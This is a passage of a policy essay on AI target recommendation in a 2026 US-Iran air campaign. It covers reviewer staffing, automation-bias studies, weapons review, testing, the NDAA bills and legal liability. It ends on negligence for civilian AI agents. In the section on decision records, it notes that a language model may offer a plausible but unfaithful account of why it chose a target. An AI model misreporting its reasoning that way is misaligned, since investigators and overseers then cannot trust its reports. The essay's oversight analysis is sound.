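By 6 April the US count had passed 13,000. The Jerusalem Post (2026) puts Israel's at around 4,000, which makes about 17,000 targets in 40 days. The sum is rough because a "target" can be one launcher or a whole base. Israel's 4,000 targets had about 6,700 components, and its aircraft attacked them some 10,800 times. US officials had already reported 15,000 joint targets by day 14, and *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes more than half of those to Israel. That is more than Israel's total for the whole 40 days, so the two militaries can't have been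 using the same unit throughout. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* (2026), a count from outside the armed forces, documents 12,798 attacks in 6,324 incidents and does not claim to be complete.

### The staff that a review would need

Suppose each of 1,000 targets gets half an hour of one reviewer's time. That takes 500 reviewer-hours. To finish in one day, the force needs about 21 reviewers working at every hour, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

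| Review of each target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | People at work at every hour of one day |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 12.5 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 |
| 30 minutes by each of two reviewers | 1,000 | 42 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 167 |

These are small numbers for a force that can bomb 1,000 places in a day. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, half an hour on each of those targets costs $50,000. CSIS puts the price of one long-range missile at about $3.5 million. Trained analysts are harder to get than the money to pay them. A force can't train 63 of them in a week, but it can in the years it spends preparing a target list.

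Some of the known staffing figures are much lower. Before 2026, a 20-person cell in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people each spent an eight-hour shift only on review, they could give each of 1,000 targets just under ten minutes. In one such shift, the one remaining member of Central Command's civilian harm team could have given each first-day target 29 seconds.

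*Project Maven*, on the personal website heltaher, cites a targeting officer's estimate that an analyst could process 80 potential targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. The estimate is second-hand, and "processing" a target may mean sorting it for others to examine, so the figure is weak evidence of how long anyone took to approve a strike.

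The strike rate isn't good evidence of that either. CSIS points out that on the first day, US forces worked through a list that Central Command had kept for years. Analysts may have spent days on some entries long before the war. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS thinks the original list was running out by then, and new targets came more slowly because someone had to identify and validate each one. *US-Iran war in numbers* (The Independent, 2026) gives an average of 273 a day for the last two weeks. At half an hour each, reviewing 300 to 500 new targets a day would occupy seven to eleven people around the clock.

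McAvoy and colleagues are right that AI can produce targets faster than people can validate them, but how far reviewers fall behind depends on how many of them a force employs and how many proposals it acts on. The long-standing target list doesn't prove the Pentagon right, since the Minab school was apparently on it. A target that someone examined thoroughly in 2015 still needs a review in 2026, though a shorter one.

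In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, says operators' windows for reviewing intelligence were "exceedingly small". The Pentagon has published no review times that would confirm or refute this. For Gaza, one of Abraham's sources did give a review time, 20 seconds per name, though other researchers think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

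### Following bad advice

A few minutes of review time helps little if the reviewer accepts whatever appears on the screen. Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good recommendations.

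Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment with a military task in 2022, testing 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Their results, published in 2024, suggested that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it, while people who know more judge it better.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the participant then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers chose at random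 whether the suggestion was right and whether to describe its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than similar civilians but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

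The paper describes both sets of percentages as covering cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed. With 702 people doing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 1,560 trials with AI advice in total, and the paper counts 1,592. If trials with agreement are included, someone who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as rejecting good advice, so the 45 per cent is poor evidence that people distrust machines.

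Counting every trial also makes automation bias look rarer than it was. A separate analysis in the paper covers only the trials with wrong AI advice and adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. If 100 of a program's 1,000 proposals were wrong, reviewers who behaved like the cadets would approve about eight of the wrong ones, and reviewers who behaved like the public about 18.

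A real targeting cell could easily do worse. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the suggestion, but an analyst usually sees a program's proposal first. They judged only ten aircraft, whereas an analyst might have several hundred files to judge at the end of a night shift. These percentages also come from the easier rounds, in which every fact the cadets needed was in the picture. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure errors of omission. Staff at Central Command would have made this kind of error if they expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and assumed that anything it didn't flag was current. The cadets were volunteers and had not yet served as officers.

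In the studies reviewed by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Nine studies found the bias and four didn't. All four had tested experts on such tasks, while many of the nine had used paid online participants, who gained by finishing quickly and had no stake in judging, for example, whether a stranger would reoffend.

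That suggests conditions matter at least as much as psychology. A professional analyst who knows the district and will answer for mistakes resembles the experts. But if the same analyst must clear 300 files by morning for a superior who counts approvals, the analyst's incentives are closer to those of the online workers.

Distrust of a machine can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information. Training that only teaches reviewers to be suspicious of machines would not have helped that crew.

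### What reduces the bias

Kahn and colleagues draw on a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it themselves. Explanations, which engineers often propose as a remedy, can backfire. A simplistic explanation may persuade readers without informing them, and a very demanding one may lead busy readers, especially those who know little about AI, to give up and trust the result.

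Telling people how well a program has been tested helps some of them. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the program as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The matched sample of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which may be why they used the information, but the experiment can't show that the teaching caused the difference, because cadets also began with more experience of AI and were much better at identifying aircraft.

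Making the program more accurate doesn't solve the problem. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. After 95 good proposals in a row, a reviewer has learned that checking is usually wasted effort. The total number of mistakes may still fall because the program makes fewer, but the force can't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors as they did when the program was less accurate.

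In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl writes that time restrictions to slow people down and other rules forcing them to engage with a program's output may reduce the risk but probably won't be enough. Greipl gives the example of a program that classifies a disabled civilian's unusual gait as a threat. An analyst who also assumes that people who move oddly are dangerous will not notice the mistake even with another ten minutes.

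### Is human approval enough?

Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official added that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. This is correct about who is responsible, and nobody in the debate disputes it. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Hegseth's statement that "humans make decisions" would still be true if an officer approved a strike every 30 seconds.

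Witnesses made a similar objection before Congress in September, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nearly all of the six military AI bills that senators introduced in May and June require some form of human control. One would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for extra review, and another would sort AI tools by how much human judgement they need. But Just Security finds that none of the six fully defines meaningful control, and that they leave open how much time, information and independence an operator must have.

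The ICRC's concern about the "human rubber stamp" covers the quality of the decision as well as who makes it. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) recounts that in August the ICRC and the United Nations warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line". That warning was about weapons that target people autonomously, and it doesn't imply that the ICRC wants to prohibit recommendations that a person checks.

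Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on AI-based targeting decisions until states meet several conditions. Two of these are that the speed and scale of operations stay within users' "cognitive capacities" and that life-and-death decisions always involve informed deliberation. The organisation does not quantify either condition. A state could in principle meet both by hiring reviewers and slowing down, but it would also have to meet the conditions on data, reliability and transparency.

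Article 36 is a British disarmament group named after the treaty's article on reviewing new weapons. In March its staff members Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, called on states to halt the use of AI as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules. They object to hurried approvals, but also to collecting data on a whole population so that a program can label some of its members for attack. They want people to have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems. More reviewers, better reviewers or more time for each file would not resolve their objection to the data collection.

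The main disagreement is over what a human decision has to involve and what armed forces may do while nobody can show that reviews work. The Pentagon treats approval by a responsible person as sufficient and continues using the systems. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 want states to stop using them until they can show that reviews work.

There is a good case for stopping the use of these systems, because the harm is irreversible and armed forces that promise better protection for civilians have published little evidence for it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an Airwars investigation of early US use of AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm. It also can't show that the software increased the harm, because information about which strikes used it is still classified.

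A halt would also have drawbacks. The same systems that speed up targeting also carry warnings to aircrew. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that a senior US commander credited AI with cutting the delay in getting intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A halt limited to target recommendations could preserve those warnings, but forces would still lose any lawful targets that analysts miss. It also would not prevent errors that people make without AI. If the school at Minab was on a list that analysts compiled by hand, a ban on AI recommendations would not have removed it.

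It is also unclear what the halt would cover. Suppose a program recommends attacking a warehouse because of unusual traffic there, and analysts then spend two days confirming from other sources that it holds missiles. Guyot and Moyes want future rules to stop AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions, and this strike would meet that standard. But their interim halt would seem to prohibit it because AI recommended the target. Limiting the number of recommendations a force may act on to the number it can properly check would allow this strike while stopping the mass approvals that worry every critic. It wouldn't answer the objection to surveillance, which needs separate rules.

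### Making a review effective

Reviewers benefit most from evidence that the program didn't use. A reviewer could have studied the old database entry for the Minab school for half an hour without finding the error, but would probably have found it within five minutes of seeing a recent photograph. Time and independence therefore can't substitute for each other, and a record of only the time reviewers spent is of little use.

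A 2019 case shows what can happen when people act on a program's detection without gathering other evidence. During the US raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, most surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven correctly detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, but only other evidence could have shown who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that it killed two farm workers on their way home and that a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

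Reviewers also have to be independent of each other. If one reviewer misses 20 per cent of a program's errors, a second who works separately and misses the same share will reduce the errors missed by both to 4 per cent. But the figure stays near 20 per cent if the second reviewer defers to the first one's approval, or if both study the same misleading image. Where possible, each should record a judgement on the raw evidence before seeing the program's conclusion, as the cadets did.

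The time allowed should depend on what could be wrong and who would be harmed. For a radar station in open desert, a reviewer may only need to look at a recent image and check the coordinates. For a house, the reviewer needs to know who lives there and whether the suspect and the family are at home, which could take hours of observation. An average can hide how little time was spent on homes. A force that spent 55 minutes on each runway and five on each home could truthfully report an average of 30 minutes per target. A commander may have only moments when the enemy is about to fire, but a deadline that the force set for itself is a much weaker excuse for a short review.

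Reviewers need the authority to refuse a target, and the procedure has to make refusal easy. If time runs out before a reviewer has finished, the target should come off that night's list. An officer who overrules a reviewer should have to record a reason specific to that target. A general reason such as "expediency", for which commanders have bypassed warnings, should not be enough. Superiors shouldn't rate reviewers by how many targets they clear. A low refusal rate may mean that the program works well or that reviewers have stopped checking. One way to find out is to add known civilians' files to the queue without telling the reviewers, and see whether they reject them.

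These safeguards fail if the queue is too long, so the number of reviewers has to limit the number of approvals. Suppose 20 reviewers are on duty at all times, which gives 480 hours of review a day. If 300 isolated military sites need 20 minutes each, they take 100 hours. If each house needs an hour from each of two reviewers, the remaining 380 hours are enough for 190 houses. The cap that day is therefore 490 targets. If the program proposes 1,000 houses, 810 of them wait. Commanders may raise the cap by adding reviewers, but not by shortening the reviews.

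One military objection is that an enemy with fewer scruples won't wait for a review. A force can hold some reviewers in reserve for targets that are about to move or fire. It is doubtful how much the extra speed helps with the rest. By July, after more than 13,000 strikes, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Iran's resilience doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have worked better, but it makes it harder to claim that checking each target for another half hour would have lost the war.

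A cap also has to change in response to mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a pause need not stop a whole campaign. After Minab, Central Command could have suspended strikes on all targets based on old database entries until someone had looked at a new picture of each one, while continuing to attack launchers that its crews could see.

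## What must be done before deployment, and who answers for a bad recommendation?

Before an army uses a program against real targets, it can find and correct many of the program's faults without anyone being killed. International law provides for a legal review of new weapons at this stage, but lawyers disagree about whether the review covers software that only gives advice.

### Weapons review

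Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state that develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually ask whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty bans it. They consider the weapon's normal, expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse. States don't have to publish the results, and only a minority of the treaty's parties have disclosed a formal procedure. The United States is not a party to the treaty but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

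The argument against reviewing decision-support systems is that a recommendation doesn't injure anyone by itself. Armies don't review maps, binoculars or weather forecasts as weapons, although all of them help with attacks. If everything that informs an attack needed review, a state might have to review every spreadsheet in a headquarters. On this view, the state has already reviewed the bomb, and the commander is responsible for where it goes.

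The case for reviewing systems that only give advice starts from the words "means or method", which are broader than "weapon". An army that finds its targets by scoring a whole population is arguably using a different method of warfare from one whose analysts build a file on each suspect, even if both drop the same bomb. Exempting advice would also treat the same software inconsistently. Lawyers would review an image classifier as part of the weapon if engineers put it in a missile to pick the target in flight. The same classifier can make the same mistakes on a headquarters screen, where the only added protection is a person who may be too rushed to catch them.

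The second argument is better, provided that states draw the line by what the software does. A program that nominates targets, ranks them or estimates civilian harm influences judgements that the law assigns to the attacker, while a payroll program doesn't. Some cases are harder, such as a tool that translates intercepted phone calls. It seems harmless, but translating "wedding" as "operation" could put a house on a target list.

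Even so, the Article 36 test suits this software poorly. An army could lawfully use almost any decision-support system somewhere, so a simple pass means little. A useful review would set conditions on use, such as the permitted terrain, the maximum age of the data and the independent check required after each recommendation.

A state that thinks Article 36 doesn't apply to a system still has to test it, because a commander who relies on an untested system cannot know how much checking its proposals need, and so cannot show that the checking was adequate. Whether Article 36 applies mainly affects when the system is examined. Under Article 36, lawyers examine it while the ministry can still refuse to buy it. Without that review, the first person to ask about its error rate may be an officer reviewing targets for that night.

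US policy has a similar gap. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets out which senior officials must review and approve autonomous weapons. The department revised it in early 2023 for the first time since 2012 (DefenseScoop, *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps*, 2023). By that December, the department had not confirmed whether any system had gone through the process. Because the directive covers weapon systems, planning software such as Maven can fall outside it.

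### What the tests have to show

In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its score fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security. The software has since changed a great deal, and the Pentagon has not released comparable figures for the version it used in Iran.

The old figures are still a useful example of how much a headline score can omit. They don't include how often Maven mistook a bus or a tractor for a tank, an error that can kill civilians. They also don't include a score for analysts in snow, so we can't tell from them whether people would have done better than Maven in those conditions.

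They also don't show how an analyst and the program would perform together. Suppose there are 100 tanks, the analyst alone finds 84, the program alone finds 60, and their misses are unrelated. If the team follows up everything that either one flags, it will find about 94 tanks but have to deal with both sets of false alarms. If it accepts only what both flag, it will find about 50. If the analyst defers to the program, the team will find 60, fewer than the analyst would find alone. Because the result depends on how the analyst and the program are combined, an army has to test them together, following the procedure it will use in war.

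The test conditions also have to be realistic. The *HALO Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Senate, would require tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence. The test area needs buses, farm vehicles, ambulances and families on the move as well as tanks, and the operators should work at the pace set by the war plan. If the plan calls for 1,000 targets a day, a trial with 50 is weak evidence of how the system and its operators will perform. Testers can also plant an outdated database entry and see whether the software flags it or the staff notice it. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike, and such a trial could have shown whether it did.

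Another of the Senate bills, from Elissa Slotkin, would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. That is a sensible minimum for recommendation software too, but it doesn't limit the total number of mistakes, which rises if the software makes more recommendations at the same error rate.

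The testers should not work for the supplier or for the unit that wants the system. Under the Senate's draft defence bill, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

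No trial can reproduce a war that has not started, but an army can reduce this problem by first running the program silently alongside its analysts in a real operation. The army compares the two sets of results, and nobody acts on the program's proposals until its results compare well enough with the analysts'.

### Testing again after an update

An update can make a program more dangerous without changing its average error rate. Suppose a program wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles in a test, none of them ambulances. After an update it again flags 20, but eight are ambulances. Only a test that reports errors separately for each type of vehicle would reveal this. The operators also need retraining, because they have learned the old version's weaknesses and will look for mistakes where the old version made them.

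Developers of large language models release new versions every few months, and the US House of Representatives wants the Pentagon to adopt them quickly. Section 1523 of its defence bill, in the committee text reproduced on the legislation site Bill Sponsor, sets a goal of running AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It requires security assessments and compliance with existing testing rules, but does not mention tests of target recommendations. The section excludes platforms built for a single mission, so it is unclear whether it would apply to Maven.

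Thirty days may be enough to run a new model against a stored library of test scenes, which a computer can do overnight. Trials with operators in several settings take longer. The department can meet both aims if it first approves a new model for office work and keeps it out of targeting until it has passed those trials.

### Records that can reconstruct a decision

An investigator has to know what information the people who approved a strike had. The army should therefore keep the recommendation exactly as it appeared on the screen, including its dates and warnings, along with the data behind it and the program's version and threshold. The record should also show who reviewed the recommendation, what other evidence they examined and why they overrode any warning. The army should keep records of the recommendations that reviewers rejected, too.

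The Senate bill would require systems to keep records of target selection data and "logic". For a program that follows written rules, the logic is the list of rules. A large neural network has no such list, so saving its exact version and inputs is more useful, because investigators can then run it again. For a language model, investigators also need the original question and answer, because the model may answer the same question differently the next time. If they ask the model afterwards why it chose a building, it may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the choice.

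Just Security criticises the Senate proposals for giving little guidance on which records an army must keep to reconstruct a decision or explain it to the victims. How long it must keep them is just as important. The Dutch state was unable to justify its 2007 bombing near Chora when it had to do so fifteen years later.

Armies already hold most of their targeting material in classified systems, which weakens the objection that a complete archive would be valuable to enemy spies. Software can also save the material without slowing anyone down. Control of the archive is a more delicate issue, because an investigator can't rely on a record that the unit that carried out the strike can edit or delete.

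### What Congress has proposed

The defence bills are this year's versions of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets policy for the US military. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists them as H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft was the committee's first attempt to regulate in this area.

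The committee took much of its text from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight.

| | Senate committee bill | House bill (committee text) |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Commanders and operators must be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force | Procedures must identify who authorises, supervises and terminates the use of force |
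| Testing | Reviews of the design and again before fielding, plus tests in realistic conditions | Testing in proportion to the risk, and training in how far to rely on AI |
| Records | Target selection data and logic | "Appropriate" auditability and traceability |
| Incidents | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
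| Directive 3000.09 | Puts its review process into law | The Pentagon must revise it within a year, and must also set rules for software that recommends targets or helps plan attacks |

The Senate version contains firmer duties, but some of them fit autonomous weapons better than advice. Section 1647 covers AI used in targeting, but it defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as the ability to stop the system's use of force. That ability doesn't apply to a program that only puts a house on a list, because the program uses no force. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a Senate bill with a similar approach, defines the use of force as applying military force against a target. An officer could have every power in the definition of "ultimate human responsibility" and still have no time to check the house. Section 1653 would require regulations that keep the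 use of force under an accountable human chain of command, but it also doesn't specify what the people responsible must check.

The House version has better coverage because Section 1524 expressly includes software for planning, target development, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change". Clark wants some control because conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas nobody can easily follow how an AI system reached its plan. In the same article, Bill Bender, a retired general, also supports oversight but worries that restrictions will outlast the faults that justified them.

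The weakness of section 1524 is how much it leaves to the Pentagon. The Pentagon would write the requirements, which have to be "appropriate and operationally responsive". The section also provides for criteria for rapidly fielding a new version after a material change to software or data. It requires periodic review but doesn't clearly require a new test before anyone uses the changed system.

A compromise that combined the House's coverage with the Senate's duties would be stronger than either bill, but it would still need a better definition of an incident. If software correctly processes an old record and recommends bombing a building that has since become a school, an official could conclude that the system did not fail and report nothing. Few of the Senate proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm, and according to Just Security, none systematically requires an assessment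 of civilian harm before deployment. A repository should record every strike that harms civilians after an AI recommendation, even if no one has found a fault in the software.

The Coons-Reed bill would also exempt some weapon systems from legal and review requirements if the defence secretary decides that they are safer and more reliable than the alternatives and that people supervise them continuously, and if Congress doesn't object. The secretary would need good test results to make that decision, but the exemption would remove some of the reviews that might produce them.

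A separate House bill comes closest to the ordinary duty to verify. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for the first five years after enactment, with an exemption for missile defence. The rule is simple and an auditor could enforce it, but a non-AI source can also be wrong or out of date, as the entry for the Minab school apparently was. The rule would work better if the second source also had to be recent and separate from the data the program used. The five-year limit is hard to defend, since the need for independent evidence depends on how well a system performs, not on how long the law has existed.

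None of this was law when the latest reports appeared. In July, Senate Democrats stopped the defence bill from advancing because of the Iran war (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its version that month by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 12 November, Democrats were trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Congress usually votes on a compromise text in December or January, and negotiators can drop any of the AI sections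 before then.

### A hidden error rate and a skipped check

Suppose a company's tests show that 30 of every 100 buildings its program recommends attacking in cities are wrong targets. The company gives the army only the result for open country, where five in 100 are wrong. Army rules require an analyst to check each building against a recent image that the program did not use, and this check catches four errors in five. One night a commander who is behind schedule skips the check for a building that turns out to be a home, and the strike kills nine people.

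Based on the commander's figures, skipping the check would raise the number of wrong strikes from one to five per 100 recommendations. It actually raised the number from six to 30. The company had concealed most of the danger. But the army required the check because, even with an honestly reported error rate, no one would know which buildings had been recommended by mistake.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, including acts that violate their orders. The check was available and required, so the state did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The state can sue the company, but it can't use the company's deceit as a defence against the victims' state.

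If the commander had made the check and a misleading image had hidden the mistake, the state's position would be much better. A court might then ask why officials had sent the program into a city relying on a supplier's figure for open country. If they had tested it themselves, they would probably have discovered the problem. State responsibility is also mostly a matter between states. Relatives who sue may find that domestic law gives them no claim, as Abdul Hanan did in Germany.

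### When a mistake becomes a crime

The commander breached the duty to verify, but a war crimes conviction is unlikely. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must generally prove intent and knowledge. The relevant crimes are intentionally directing an attack at civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The commander was careless in believing the building was a headquarters, but a real mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge.

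Some courts, including the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, have accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. Under that standard, the company's lie helps the commander's defence, because the commander knowingly accepted a risk of only about one in 20, not one in three. If the screen had shown the true figure, a prosecutor could argue that the commander consciously accepted a serious chance of bombing a family. Even then, the commander would have known only that 30 in 100 recommendations are wrong, not that this one was.

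Military law can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime, for example as dereliction of duty. In October 2015 the crew of a US aircraft mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but charged none with a crime, on the grounds that war crimes are typically intentional acts. Many saw this as far too lenient, but discipline without criminal charges is also the most likely outcome for a commander who trusts a bad recommendation.

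The commander's superiors can also be criminally liable, under the doctrine of command responsibility, if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a program is not a subordinate. If the commander in the example committed no crime, the superior can't be liable under this doctrine either.

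Article 86 of the treaty is a broader rule that also covers failures that are not crimes. A superior who has information that subordinates are breaching the treaty, and who does not do what is feasible to stop them, may face disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility. If the superior received records showing that staff had skipped 60 checks that week, discipline would be justified even if no prosecutor could bring a case. A superior who ordered staff to skip the checks would be directly responsible for the order.

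Legal responsibility can change once the army learns how often the system is wrong. Suppose investigators visit 100 struck buildings a month later and find that about 30 were homes. Anyone who reads their report and keeps approving recommendations without checks can no longer rely on the company's figure. Conduct that was careless before the report may now be reckless. This is another reason to investigate strikes promptly, but it also gives an army that fears prosecution an incentive not to investigate. A rule that holds superiors responsible for what they should have known weakens that incentive.

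### The company and its staff

The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. Under the Rome Statute, an executive could be guilty of helping with a war crime, but generally only if he acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Other courts have required only knowledge. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and a colleague, whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B, after finding that they knew the SS was using it to kill people. The executives in the example wanted to keep a contract and knew of no planned crime, so they meet neither standard. Their case would be closer to Tesch's if they kept supplying their program after learning that an army was using it to deliberately select civilians as targets.

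Fraud is a more promising charge. In the United States, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly deceived it to get paid, but that money goes mainly to the government rather than to the family in the house.

The family would probably lose if it sued the company in an American court. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v United States*, in 1992. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs its force against. Outside war, a company that hid such an error rate would face claims for negligence or a defective product.

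One reason for this protection is that judges are badly placed to second-guess combat. Another is that suppliers might refuse to build useful systems if every wartime error led to a lawsuit. Neither reason is persuasive when a company has concealed a test result from its customer. A court could decide that the company lied without judging anyone's conduct in battle. Legislators could remove the protection for that case alone, which would give suppliers a strong reason to disclose their test results.

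A company engineer who fixes a general fault at an office in California is remote from any attack, but one who works inside a targeting cell and lowers the threshold because the commander wants more targets by morning is helping to plan attacks. It would be hard to deny that the duties in Article 57 apply to the second engineer. That engineer may also be taking a direct part in hostilities, and would lose a civilian's protection from attack while doing so. Companies that send staff to such jobs should tell them this.

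### Can a supplier set limits?

A supplier often knows better than its customer what the system can't do reliably. The supplier can refuse a sale, write limits into the contract or build them into the software. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected safeguards that Anthropic had proposed for its contract. According to Just Security, the department then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. US forces still reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran campaign.

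The dispute suggests that a limit in one company's contract is weak if the customer can go to a competitor. Governments can also reasonably object that elected officials should decide how an army fights, and that no army can depend on a supplier that might withdraw a system during a war. The answer to both problems is legislation that binds every supplier and the army itself. The Senate committee's draft moves in that direction. It would ban AI from applying lethal force without appropriate human judgement and from monitoring or targeting people in the United States, but neither ban would stop a person from approving a bad recommendation.

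An army that rejects a contractual limit on using a model still knows why the supplier proposed it. If the supplier says that nobody has tested the model for identifying people in cities, the contract may still leave the army free to use it there. But because its planners know the model is untested for that purpose, the duty to verify requires them to test it first or establish each target by other means.

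## What comparable care should civilian AI agents take?

A civilian AI agent can do serious harm by deleting a company's records, committing its user to a contract or publishing a false accusation. People harmed in these ways often turn first to negligence law, which requires people and companies to take reasonable care. As with attacks, the outcome of a claim often depends on which precautions someone should have taken.

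### Negligence and the Hand formula

A claimant has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm. The defendant must have owed the claimant reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

US courts sometimes decide whether a defendant breached the duty of care by using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner breached the duty by leaving out a precaution if its burden (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies the formula to the safeguards in AI systems.

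Suppose an accounting firm tells an agent to clear duplicate files from a client's storage. There is a 1 per cent chance that the agent has mistaken the only copy of some records for a duplicate, and reconstructing them would cost the client $200,000, so the expected loss is $2,000. Asking an employee to confirm the deletion costs $5 in working time. If the employee would catch 80 per cent of such errors, the check saves $1,600 on average, so the firm owes it to the client. The check would cover its $5 cost even if it caught only one such error in 400.

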